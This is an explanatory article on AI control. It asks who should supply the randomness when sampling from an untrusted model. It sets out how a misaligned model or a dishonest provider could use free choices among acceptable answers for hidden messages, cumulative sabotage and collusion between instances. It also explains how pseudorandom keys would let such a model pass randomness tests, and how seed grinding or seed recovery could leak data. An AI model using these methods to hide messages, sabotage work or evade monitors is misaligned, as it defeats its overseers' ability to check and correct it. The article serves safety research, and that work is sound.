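# Who should supply the randomness when sampling from an untrusted AI model?

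## What is random in a model's output, and who could exploit it?

A language model computes only probabilities, and sampling is the step that turns them into text. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Separate software draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different answers, and for most requests many of them are acceptable.

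Random numbers settle which of a model's possible outputs the user gets. They can come from the company that runs the model or from an outside party. In a looser sense, they can also come from the model, when it names a number or makes up a string in its text. The source matters when someone distrusts the model or the company, because whoever controls the choice of output can use it to pass on a message or serve a purpose unknown to the user.

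### From probabilities to a token

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) separates two operations that most accounts treat as one. The software may first reshape the distribution, for instance by deleting very unlikely tokens or changing the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the distribution favors likely tokens. It then draws a token, and only this step is random. An operator could avoid randomness by always taking the most probable token, but this "greedy" method produces flat text that tends to get stuck in loops, so conversational systems normally sample.

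Suppose a model is writing code and its next token will be a variable name. Three tokens remain after any reshaping: "total" with probability 0.5, "sum" with 0.3 and "result" with 0.2.

The inverse probability transform gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to the token's probability. "Total" covers 0 to 0.5, "sum" covers 0.5 to 0.8, and "result" covers the rest. A generator supplies a number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token whose stretch contains u. If u is 0.62, the token is "sum". A uniform number falls in a stretch with probability equal to the stretch's length, so the software picks each token with the correct probability.

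The Gumbel-max method uses one uniform random number, U, for each candidate token. It converts U into "Gumbel noise", G = −log(−log U), adds G to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The calculation below uses 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80 as the three uniform numbers.

| Token | p | log p | U | G | log p + G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.40 | 0.087 | −0.606 |
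| sum | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −1.390 |
| result | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.80 | 1.500 | −0.109 |

"Result" wins this time, although it was the least likely of the three. Its chance of winning any given draw is exactly 20%. The total for a token of probability p stays below x with probability exp(−p·e^(−x)), so its density at x is p·e^(−x)·exp(−p·e^(−x)). The token wins at x if all the others fall below x, which happens with probability exp(−(1−p)·e^(−x)). Multiplying the density by this probability gives p·e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)). This is p times the Gumbel density, which integrates to 1, so the token's chance of winning is p.

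Both methods are widely used. Gumbel-max suits graphics processors because it needs only one pass over the vocabulary, with no sorting or running totals. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that most modern inference engines use it, including vLLM, a popular program for serving models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that Ollama and Hugging Face's software use the inverse transform.

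Both methods are deterministic once they have their random numbers. In practice, those numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that expands one starting number, the seed, into as many random-looking values as the software needs. In the scheme of Rinberg and colleagues, the generator combines the seed with the token's position in the answer. If a seed yields 0.62 at position 17, it does so every time, and applying 0.62 to the distribution above always gives "sum". That token becomes part of the context for position 18, so the seed also determines the next token and, by repetition, the whole answer, apart from occasional differences from rounding in the hardware.

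The seed determines the output only in combination with the sampling method and its settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, for example, squares the three probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the same 0.62 now selects "total". Reproducing an answer later therefore requires the model, prompt, sampling method and settings as well as the seed.

Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at the segment. The model determines the lengths of the pieces, and the dart carries no information about language. Someone who wants to influence the answer can tamper with the dart or the lengths, and protecting one does not necessarily protect the other.

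### Many acceptable answers

Suppose a user asks for a short program to add up the invoices in a file, and a reviewer would accept any of eight versions and give them all the same score. The versions differ in three ways: the loop can be a "for" loop or a "while" loop, the running total can be named "total" or "sum", and the helper function can go above or below the main one. The free choice in a task is the choice among acceptable answers.

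Choosing one of eight items can encode log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the program's author has agreed on a numbering of the items with a receiver (an accomplice or a later instance of the same model that reads the code), the choice can convey any number from 0 to 7. A free choice used this way is a hidden channel. Rinberg and colleagues use the established term steganography, which means hiding a message in innocuous-looking data. Over 86 such tasks, the channel can carry 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

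A model could use its choice of version for sabotage as well as for messages. Suppose that one of the eight versions makes a later break-in slightly easier, in a way the reviewer does not notice. Across ten such tasks, a random draw would pick that version in all ten about once in a billion tries. A model that chooses deliberately can pick it every time, and its scores will look exactly like those of an honest model.

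Pfau and Irving (2025) consider under-specified work, such as coding and research advice, in *Unexploitable search*, a post from the research programme of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They assume that no single bad answer is a catastrophe, so an overseer can tolerate occasional mistakes. But a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, can still choose among correct answers so that the effects add up over many requests. They call this the exploitable search problem.

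In their formal version, x is a request, y an answer, and R(x, y) a score between 0 and 1 known to everyone. An agent A answers x with A(x), and its performance is the average of R(x, A(x)) over the requests it can expect. No efficient agent finds the best answer every time, so the yardstick is an agent A* with a near-optimal average. The misaligned agent has to stay within a small margin ε of A*. Inside that margin Pfau and Irving consider two goals it might have:

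1. There is a secret second reward S, and the agent would like its answers to score well on S too.
2. The agent holds some extra bits z, unrelated to the request, and would like its answers to convey them. In technical terms, it wants the channel from z to y to have a high Shannon capacity, which is the number of bits per use that a receiver could reliably recover.

The first goal matters more for safety, but it is harder to work with because nobody can write down S in advance, whereas the second definition does not mention S. Pfau and Irving argue that the first roughly follows from the second, because agents that cannot use their answers as a high-capacity channel will have difficulty optimising other functions.

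If an arrangement lets an agent steer towards whichever of the eight programs suits its hidden aim, the same steering would let an agent that aims to produce program number z transmit all 3 bits of z. So if no agent can send those bits through an arrangement, no agent can steer, and an agent with a hidden aim gets its preferred program no more often than it would by chance. The argument has to cover every aim an agent might have, because measuring how much information one particular model's answers convey would miss a model that always picks the program with the weakness. That model serves its aim perfectly but sends no information, because its choice never varies.

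The number of bits is also only a rough measure of the risk, because it reflects how many options the model has, not how much depends on the choice. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) considers a very similar problem, in which an untrusted optimiser returns an answer that meets the stated threshold, but nobody can rule out that it also selected the answer for some other purpose. In the discussion under that post, a critic imagined a plan for curing cancer that requires a database. Two common products would work equally well, but one has insecure default settings through which the optimiser itself would probably leak onto the internet, so one bit of free choice would be enough to cause the leak. Another commenter replied that the example gives the optimiser far more than one bit, because it assumes that the optimiser can also choose which decision its one bit controls. If only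 two complete plans are acceptable, the optimiser may choose between them, but they may not differ in which database they use. The reply seems right, and it means that a small number of bits is reassuring only if the model could not also choose which parts of the answer those bits would determine.

People disagree about how much of the problem is new. Pfau and Irving give the example of research sabotage, in which a model asked which experiments to run first gives sound advice but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is ordinary sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A judge able to recognise the oversight would prefer an answer that mentioned it, so training could in principle correct the behaviour. The commenter considered the central case to be an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also, for example,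 introduces a subtle security flaw. Someone replied that a difference remains when the harm builds up over many steps and no reviewer can take in all of them at once. The objection doesn't apply to the program with eight versions, because that example assumes there is no better version for a judge to prefer.

Other safety proposals have the same gap. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) outline an argument for the safety of an AI research agent that is trained and checked using debates between models. They concede in a footnote that questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" may let through claims that are true but subtly misleading, and that other methods might be needed to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda lists as an open problem whether anyone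 can prove that a system picks arbitrarily among equally good options and does not exploit its freedom to choose. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists even a simple benchmark task that would reveal the failure among the questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work. Pfau and Irving propose a game between two models as a remedy, but they leave open how well it works with limited computing power.

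### Who might do it

The first party that could exploit the randomness is the provider, which runs the model and draws the tokens. This may be a company or an intruder who has taken over its servers. The provider can hide a message in the output without altering the model. If the honest draw gives "total" and the message requires "sum", the provider changes the random number or simply writes "sum". Rinberg and colleagues study an intruder who wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by hiding them piece by piece in ordinary answers. Data centres that serve models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, so the stolen data would be hard to notice. But once the distribution and the seed are fixed, each position has one correct token, and a verifier, someone who recomputes the answer afterwards, can see where the provider departed from it.

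A model whose own probabilities serve a hidden aim is a different adversary. It can send a 1 by giving "sum" a probability of 0.98, or a 0 by giving "total" a probability of 0.98. The bit gets through 98% of the time even if the provider is honest and the seed comes from a trusted outside source. Recomputing the answer will not expose the message, because the verifier runs the same model and gets the same skewed probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their scheme, which does not defend against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its weights.

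There is little evidence that current models sabotage their users' work in this way. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. This result is somewhat reassuring about sabotage that leaves a visible fault, but less so about sabotage through the choice among equally good answers, where a reviewer has no fault to find.

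Several instances acting together pose a further problem, whether they are copies of one model or different models. Buhl and colleagues, whose proposed system combines a research agent with a separate question-answering "oracle", call for an extra argument that the combination adds no risk, including from covert coordination between the two. Suppose two instances each write half of a program, each half has eight acceptable versions, and a security hole appears only if both instances pick the same version number. If they draw independently and uniformly, they match one time in eight. If both can see the same random value and use it to choose the number, they match every time, but each half on its own still looks like a fair draw. A public random value that helps keep a provider honest could therefore also help instances collude.

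### Hash functions and commitments

A recorded seed constrains the provider only if the provider could not have chosen that seed to get the answer it wanted. Someone therefore has to fix the seed in advance, often while keeping it secret at first, and cryptography provides the tools for this.

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The *hash function* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, lists two properties that an approved hash function must have. It must be one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, and collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

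A commitment is a published value that ties its author to a secret without revealing it. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares it to a locked, opaque box. The recipient cannot see what is inside until the sender supplies the key ("hiding"), and the sender can no longer change the contents ("binding"). Crépeau, in *Commitment*, compares it to a sealed envelope and credits the idea to Manuel Blum, who used it around 1980 for tossing a coin by telephone.

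In the common hash-based commitment scheme, the committer picks a fresh random string r and publishes H(m, r), the hash of the secret m and r. To open the commitment, the committer reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The string r matters most when m has few possible values. If m were a single bit and the committer published only H(m), a recipient could find m by hashing 0 and 1 and seeing which matched.

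## Can a model supply its own randomness?

The simplest arrangement would be to ask the model. A user who would accept any of eight programs could tell it to number them and pick one at random. Whether that is good enough depends partly on statistical quality, meaning whether the picks come out in the right proportions over many requests and without a pattern. It also depends on trust, meaning whether anyone else has grounds to believe that the model did not choose the result deliberately. Published experiments test almost entirely for quality, and most of the models do badly.

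When a model outputs a number, the provider's software draws it from the next-token distribution like any other token. If the model gave each number from 1 to 100 a probability of 1%, the pick would be as random as the provider's seed. If the model puts nearly all the probability on one number, the software will almost always draw that number, whatever the seed.

### Favourite numbers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the requests and never gave 85 of the hundred numbers. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97% of requests, and when asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. Forbidding 42 shifted the bias to 37, which then made up 52% of the answers.

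Most of the paper's experiments use GPT-4o, an old model from 2024, but a smaller set of runs covers five other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of requests. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total, and it produced 59 different numbers. A fair generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws, so GPT-5.4 was still well short of uniform.

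Jang and colleagues also gave the model explicit probabilities to follow. They scored it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's target probability and its observed share. A perfect match scores 0. A model that should say A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but always says A, scores 0.3. Over five such tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.52 on average when it gave one sample per request. When it described the distribution, either by listing 20 typical results or by stating the probabilities, the distance fell to 0.03.

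So the model had the right distribution available but didn't sample from it. In one task, it was told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 in all 200 requests. Six alternative prompts, including one that named the bias, hardly helped, leaving the distance between 0.43 and 0.52. Instructions to use the inverse probability transform also left it in that range, because the method needs a uniform random number u and the model had to make one up. Its values of u clustered as its other numbers did.

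The score for lists overstates how random the results were. The 20 results in a list had nearly the right proportions, but they came in nearly the same order in every request. For coin flips, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. Anyone who had seen one list could have guessed most of the next. Requesting a list of only one result brought back the original failure in full.

Much of the trouble seems to come from instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the tuned version was further from the target than the untuned one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.20 before tuning and 0.54 after. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate stage, it grew at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. This is plausible because training that rewards the single best answer doesn't reward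 a model for spreading its probability. Raising the temperature doesn't undo the effect. On one 70/30 task, the gap between GPT-4o's top two options was so wide that matching the target would have required a temperature of about 17, and the provider's interface allows at most 2.

Larger tests had similar results. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, on 15 standard probability distributions with 1,000 samples each. When every sample came from a separate request, ten models failed all 15 distributions, and the eleventh passed only a two-outcome draw in which one outcome had a 70% chance. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, it could use its earlier numbers to balance the later ones. The median model then passed 7% of the distributions, and the best passed 40%.

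*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) set 448 sampling problems and collected 100 answers to each. The pass mark is lenient, and an ordinary random number generator passes every problem. With reasoning switched off, the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33% of the problems, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. Switching reasoning on for four models raised their pass rates on the text and code problems by at most 3.5 percentage points.

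An attacker can exploit this bias. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models play a guard who inspects one of four servers on each request, and explicitly told them to choose all four equally often. An attacker who has studied the guard's past choices targets the server it inspects least. This attack succeeds 75% of the time against a guard that chooses uniformly, which is the lowest rate any guard can achieve. Against the three models, it would have succeeded 96.6% of the time in one case and 99.9% in the other two.

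However, researchers found in March 2026 that some frontier models matched stated probabilities well. The models named so far are all older than today's leading ones, so their results are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Those results still show that a developer cannot assume a model has this ability.

### Writing a random string first

A model's preference for 42 is a preference about answers. To get around it, *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a prompt that tells the model to first write a random string, which has no obvious connection to the answer, and then compute its choice from that string. The prompt doesn't specify how to compute the choice, and the model usually uses one of two methods. It either adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division, or uses a "rolling hash", which weights each character by its position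 before taking the remainder.

Suppose the string is "k7Q". The standard codes of its characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. For a fair coin, the model divides by 2, gets remainder 1 and answers tails. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, it can divide by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. The remainder here is 3, so it answers tails again.

Adding up the codes of many characters reduces the effect of bias in any one of them. If each character independently has a 60% chance of an odd code, a coin flip based on whether one code is odd or even is off by 10 percentage points. With the sum of 16 codes, the error is half of 0.2 to the sixteenth power, or about three parts in a trillion. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind for remainders. They also prove that suitable hash functions work when characters depend on earlier ones, as long as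 no character becomes too predictable.

The method worked well for models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others 8% each. Misaki and Akiba measured the error by Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that is 0 for a perfect match. The error fell from 0.138 with a plain request to 0.018 with the string, compared with 0.014 for a real generator on the same number of draws. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, the model roughly broke even with the method and lost without it. Models below about 8 billion parameters often got the calculation wrong.

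All of this assumes that the string varies enough between requests. If the model writes the same string twice, the calculation gives the same answer twice. Guo, Lv and colleagues checked this in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 1,000 "random" strings of 16 characters from each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. The models could use any of the 95 printable characters, but all six failed a test of whether they used them equally often. Kimi K2.5 used only 29. In a separate run, Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

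### Comparing two biased strings

Guo and colleagues propose a repair, dual-seed comparison, that tolerates a model's fondness for certain characters. The model carries out the whole procedure in its own text:

1. It writes two strings of 16 characters, and the prompt tells it to make them independent.
2. It shuffles each string separately.
3. It compares the strings position by position and writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher code, and 0 otherwise.
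4. It reads the 16 bits as a binary number and divides by 65,536, which gives a number u between 0 and 1.
5. It converts u into the distribution the user asked for, by the inverse probability transform.

With strings of only four characters, such as "m7Q#" and "kB2%", the comparisons give 1, 0, 1 and 0. Binary 1010 is 10 in decimal, so u is 10/16, or 0.625. In the earlier example of a variable name, that picks "sum".

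The bias cancels by symmetry. Suppose the model writes the characters at a given position in the two strings independently, choosing character a with the same probability p(a) in each. The chance of a in the first string and b in the second is then p(a)·p(b), the same as the chance of b in the first and a in the second. So "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, however lopsided the model's probabilities are.

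Only ties bias the result. Two independent characters match with probability γ, the sum of p(a)² over all characters, and the procedure writes 0 for a match, so the probability of a 1 is (1 − γ)/2, which is γ/2 below one half. If the model used all 95 characters equally, γ would be 1/95 and a 1 would come up 49.5% of the time. For the five models that Guo and colleagues tested with the procedure, γ was 0.020 to 0.023, so the expected shortfall is only about one percentage point. A model that wrote "#" half the time would have a γ of at least 0.25, and a 1 would come up at most 37.5% of the time. Tossing a fair coin at each tie would remove the bias, but the coin would have to come from outside the model. Skipping tied positions would also remove it, but the model would then need strings of varying length.

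The proof assumes that the two strings are independent, but they are not quite. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never wrote the same character at the same position in both strings, whereas independent strings would have matched at about 2% of positions. Fair bits at each position are also not enough if the same patterns keep recurring. The shuffle reduced the share of repeats among the opening four-character sequences of Claude Opus 4.6's strings from 53% to 5%.

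The table gives results for the simplest target, a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of samples below any given value. With 200 samples, a perfect generator averages about 0.06, and a score above 0.096 fails the test at the usual 5% level.

| Model | Plain request | One string | Two strings |
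|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

The two-string method did best in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and target distribution. The comparison is a little unfair to the single-string method, which Misaki and Akiba designed for choosing among options, not for continuous numbers. Even with the better method, Claude Opus 4.6 scored well outside the range of a fair generator. When Guo and colleagues replaced the model's strings with strings from an ordinary program and changed nothing else, its score fell to 0.055, so most of the remaining error came from the model's strings.

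### Calling a random number tool

A model that can run code can ask a conventional generator for a random number. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, this failed at first because the Gemini models wrote sensible code but set no seed. The environment that ran the code apparently started from the same seed every time, so the results repeated. The models were then told to seed the generator from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left the line out. Requests that arrived almost together could still produce clusters of the same number. Asking the model to invent a seed didn't solve the problem, because its choice of seed was biased too.

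Models are much better at using a random number than at producing one. When the prompt contained a number from a real random number generator, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more converted it into digits or bell-curve values that passed the tests. So quality is not much of a problem when a capable model gets a fresh random number from outside.

### Why passing a test does not establish trust

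If a future model passed every test above, its choices would have the right frequencies and no visible pattern, but that would not show that they were random.

A pseudorandom function turns a secret key and an input into output that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from random bits. If a model and a receiver share such a key, both can compute three bits from the key and the task for each of the programming tasks with eight acceptable versions. Suppose the bits for one task are 110 and the model's message is 011. The model flips each message bit where the computed bit is 1, gets 101, which is 5 in binary, and submits version 5. The receiver sees version 5, flips the same bits of 101 back and reads 011.

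A tester sees only a series of version numbers. If the key bits were truly random, that series would be perfectly uniform whatever the message said. The key bits come from a pseudorandom function instead, so any feasible test that could distinguish the model's series from fair draws could also distinguish that function from real randomness. By the definition of a pseudorandom function, no such test exists. The model therefore passes every feasible test while sending three bits with each choice. Over 86 tasks it can send 258 bits, as many as a model that makes no effort to hide.

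This argument assumes that the model holds a key the tester doesn't know. Copies of one model could share a key in their weights, but a tester who could find it there could read the messages. The argument also assumes that the model can compute the function accurately without writing the steps where a monitor would see them. The closest evidence comes from visible reasoning. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a simple generator and a seed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the correct digit in its written reasoning 94% of the time. On a harder generator, the models made mistakes when multiplying large numbers. A cryptographic function takes many more exact steps than either generator, and none of these experiments shows a model computing one without writing out the steps. Occasional mistakes would not protect the tester, though, because the model could repeat parts of the message to correct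 them.

The scheme also needs a fresh input each time. A model that computed its choice from the request alone would give the same answer whenever a tester repeated the request, and testers found the preference for 42 by repeating requests. The model could add an input that varies, such as the wording of its own opening sentence, which the receiver can also read.

Misaki and Akiba provide some indirect evidence that a model's output can look random without being random. They set the temperature to 0, which removes all chance from the choice of tokens, and had a model write 100 strings in succession. The longer the model reasoned before each string, the more complex the strings became and the less a standard compression program could shrink them.

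Neither string method closes this gap. With dual-seed comparison, anyone can recheck the arithmetic from the two strings, but the model wrote them. To get a 1 at some position, it can put the higher character in the first string, and it also controls the shuffle. The single-string method gives the model even more control, because it also chooses the calculation. The string can itself be the message, because 16 printable characters can hold about 105 bits and encrypted text looks like a random string. Guo and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows enough about the system or the prompt can predict their seeds, and they rule the method out for security purposes.

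A statistical test can't confirm that a model followed the procedure it wrote down. In Guo and colleagues' runs, MiniMax-M2.5 converted its 16 bits into the correct whole number less than half the time, yet for four of the five targets its final numbers fitted the right distribution about as well as the bits it had started from. These errors were presumably unintentional, but a test could miss deliberate departures from the procedure just as easily.

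Sabotage may not need any cryptography. In the example of the eight programs, one version makes a later break-in slightly easier. If that version is number 3 in one task and number 7 in the next, a model that picks it every time will produce version numbers that look like rolls of a fair eight-sided die. A tester who doesn't know which version is weak has nothing to compare them with. Real work also rarely offers many samples of the same choice, and a particular design decision may come up only once. Tests are easier to pass with fewer samples. In the runs of Abaskohi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the problems with two answers per problem, but 5% with a hundred.

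Failing a randomness test rules out a fair draw, but it doesn't suggest bad intent, since ordinary models fail constantly. At present, a model whose strings passed every test would be more unusual.

A random number tool moves the draw outside the model, which can help with trust only if the model cannot interfere with it. A model that writes the code can also write in a seed whose result it already knows, so the tool has to seed itself. Something other than the model must log each draw, or the model could report a number that the tool never returned. The model must also be unable to repeat the call until it likes the result. The log helps with this only if someone checks it and a rule made beforehand sets which draw counts. Finally, the model has to number its options before the draw, or it can assign the drawn number to the option it wants, such as a weak program.

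## What can someone do who controls the seed?

Taking the draw away from the model doesn't help if an untrusted party picks the seed. A provider that chooses its own seeds can keep trying new ones until it gets an answer it likes. The answer it sends is still a genuine sample from the unaltered model, so a verifier who recomputes it with the recorded seed will find every token correct. Cryptographers ran into the same problem forty years ago in systems for authenticating messages.

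### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may exchange messages only through the warden, who reads everything, so they must hide the plan in messages that look innocent. The real setting was arms control, where systems for verifying a nuclear test ban would let the host read each report and confirm that it contained only the agreed data.

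In the simplest example, every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever arrives and finds nothing wrong, but a receiver who can tell the two forms apart learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that digital signatures have a much wider hidden channel. In the ElGamal signature scheme, a prime p and a base w are public. The signer keeps a number u secret, publishes k = w^u, and picks a fresh random number r for each message m. The signature consists of x = w^r and a number y chosen so that ux + ry and m leave the same remainder when divided by p − 1. Anyone can check the signature by testing whether k^x · x^y equals w^m, modulo p. A signature made with any permitted r passes this check, so a dishonest signer can choose an r that encodes a secret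 message.

Take p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, and suppose the signer wants to sign the message 10 and hide the number 7 by using it as r. Then x is 5^7 modulo 23, which is 17, and y is 13, because 3·17 + 7·13 = 142, which is 10 modulo 22. An accomplice who knows u subtracts 3·17 = 51 from 10, gets 3 modulo 22, and solves 13r = 3 modulo 22 to find r = 7. Everyone else sees a valid signature. With realistic numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the open one, and if the signer encrypts it first, it looks as random as an r chosen honestly.

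Later work extended the idea to sabotaged equipment. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Young and Moti Yung showed in the 1990s that a tampered cryptographic device can leak its secret keys through output that looks normal. In 2017, Sebastian Berndt and Maciej Liskiewicz proved that replacing an algorithm with a subverted one in this way is formally equivalent to secure steganography.

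In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that unknown attackers had added code to the operating system of its NetScreen routers. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) found that part of the change replaced a constant in the random number generator, Dual EC, and that this allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt traffic. Checkoway and colleagues put their own constant into a real device and showed that they could decrypt a single session without observing any other traffic. Dual EC was already distrusted, and NIST had withdrawn it from its draft guidance in April 2014, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article.

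### The arithmetic of seed grinding

Someone who controls each random draw separately can dictate the text almost word for word. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that forced the chosen tokens in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, and in every trial on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Controlling only the seed gives a provider less power than choosing the draws directly, because a fixed generator turns the seed into draws and the provider has to accept all of them. It can only try seeds until it finds a result it likes, which is called seed grinding. Three simple calculations give upper limits on what it can gain from N tries.

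N seeds produce at most N different answers, so the choice among them carries at most log₂ N bits. Sixteen seeds give at most 4 bits, and fewer if some lead to the same answer.

If an honest answer has some property with probability p, at least one of N independent tries has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A property that honest sampling produces 5% of the time therefore appears in at least one of 16 tries 56% of the time. Choosing among N tries can make an outcome at most N times as likely as it is under honest sampling.

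The provider may also score the N answers by its own preferences and send the one that scores highest. The usual measure of how far this shifts the distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one, averaged over the answers the provider sends. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

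The formula follows from each answer's rank u, the share of ordinary answers that score below it. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density N·u^(N−1) for the best of N. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln N + (N − 1)·ln u, over best-of-N answers. For those answers ln u averages −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| Tries | Most bits | Chance of a 5% property | Chance of a 0.1% property | Largest shift (nats) |
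|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 18.5% | 0.4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 4 | 56% | 1.6% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 6 | 96% | 6.2% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 5.93 |

The shift can be much smaller than the formula gives when there are few distinct answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases in which the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. In the earlier example of eight equally likely programs, a provider that always gets its favourite has shifted the distribution by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and more tries don't increase the shift.

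Choosing the best of 16 answers is a shift of only 1.84 nats, but the chosen answer ranks on average above 94% of ordinary ones, by a standard that only the provider knows.

A provider that controls the seed can do much more if it can retry each task separately. In the earlier example, an honest draw had about a one in a billion chance of picking the one weak program out of eight in all ten tasks. If one seed governs all ten tasks, 160 tries raise that chance at most 160-fold, which still leaves it below one in a million. If each task has its own seed and the provider gets 16 tries at each, again 160 in total, it has an 88% chance of finding the weak program in any given task and a 28% chance of finding it in all ten.

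The same holds for messages. To make a whole answer match a 32-bit pattern by grinding, a provider would need about four billion tries. If it can redraw one sentence at a time, it can hide one bit in each of 32 sentences, which takes about 64 tries in total. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn analysed this method in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). The sender and receiver share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible passage, and the sender redraws each passage until it has the right bit. They proved that an observer without the key cannot feasibly distinguish the result from ordinary messages. The proof requires that no passage has a probability of one half or more, and that the sender can rewind the source and sample again as often as it likes. They warned that this might not be possible with a human writer. A provider can do it with a language model by returning to any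 point in the text and drawing again.

### Reading the seed from the text

A provider may not even have to grind. If the receiver can work out which seed produced a text, the seed itself can be the message, and one draw is enough. The receiver's task is trivial when someone publishes the seed so that others can check the answer. Mächtle and colleagues showed that it is often possible from the text alone, with no change to the model or the sampling software. These conditions have to hold:

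- The sender can set the seed.
- The receiver has the exact text, with nothing cut or paraphrased.
- The receiver has access to the same model and its token probabilities, and knows the sampling software and settings.
- The seed is short enough for a computer to try every value. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion.
- The two share the prompt. If they don't, the receiver needs a longer text, and the sampler must run without "top-p" filtering, a common rule that discards the least likely tokens.

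Mächtle and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. When they knew the prompt, they recovered the full 32-bit seed from 84.5% of 750 texts of at most 500 tokens. For some combinations of model and subject, the rate reached 100% within 300 tokens. A successful recovery took 34 seconds on average on one graphics processor. Without the prompt, most combinations reached 100% at 600 to 800 tokens.

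With the prompt known, recovery worked for about 97% of English news stories but only 57% of computer programs. In code, often only one next token is plausible, and such a token contains no information about the seed. Low temperatures have a similar effect. In a test without the prompt, recovery failed every time at a temperature of 0.1 and succeeded in under half of cases at 0.7.

If the sender encrypts the message first, statistical tests of the text won't detect it. A longer seed would stop strangers from trying every value, but it wouldn't stop accomplices, who could agree in advance to use only a small set of seeds.

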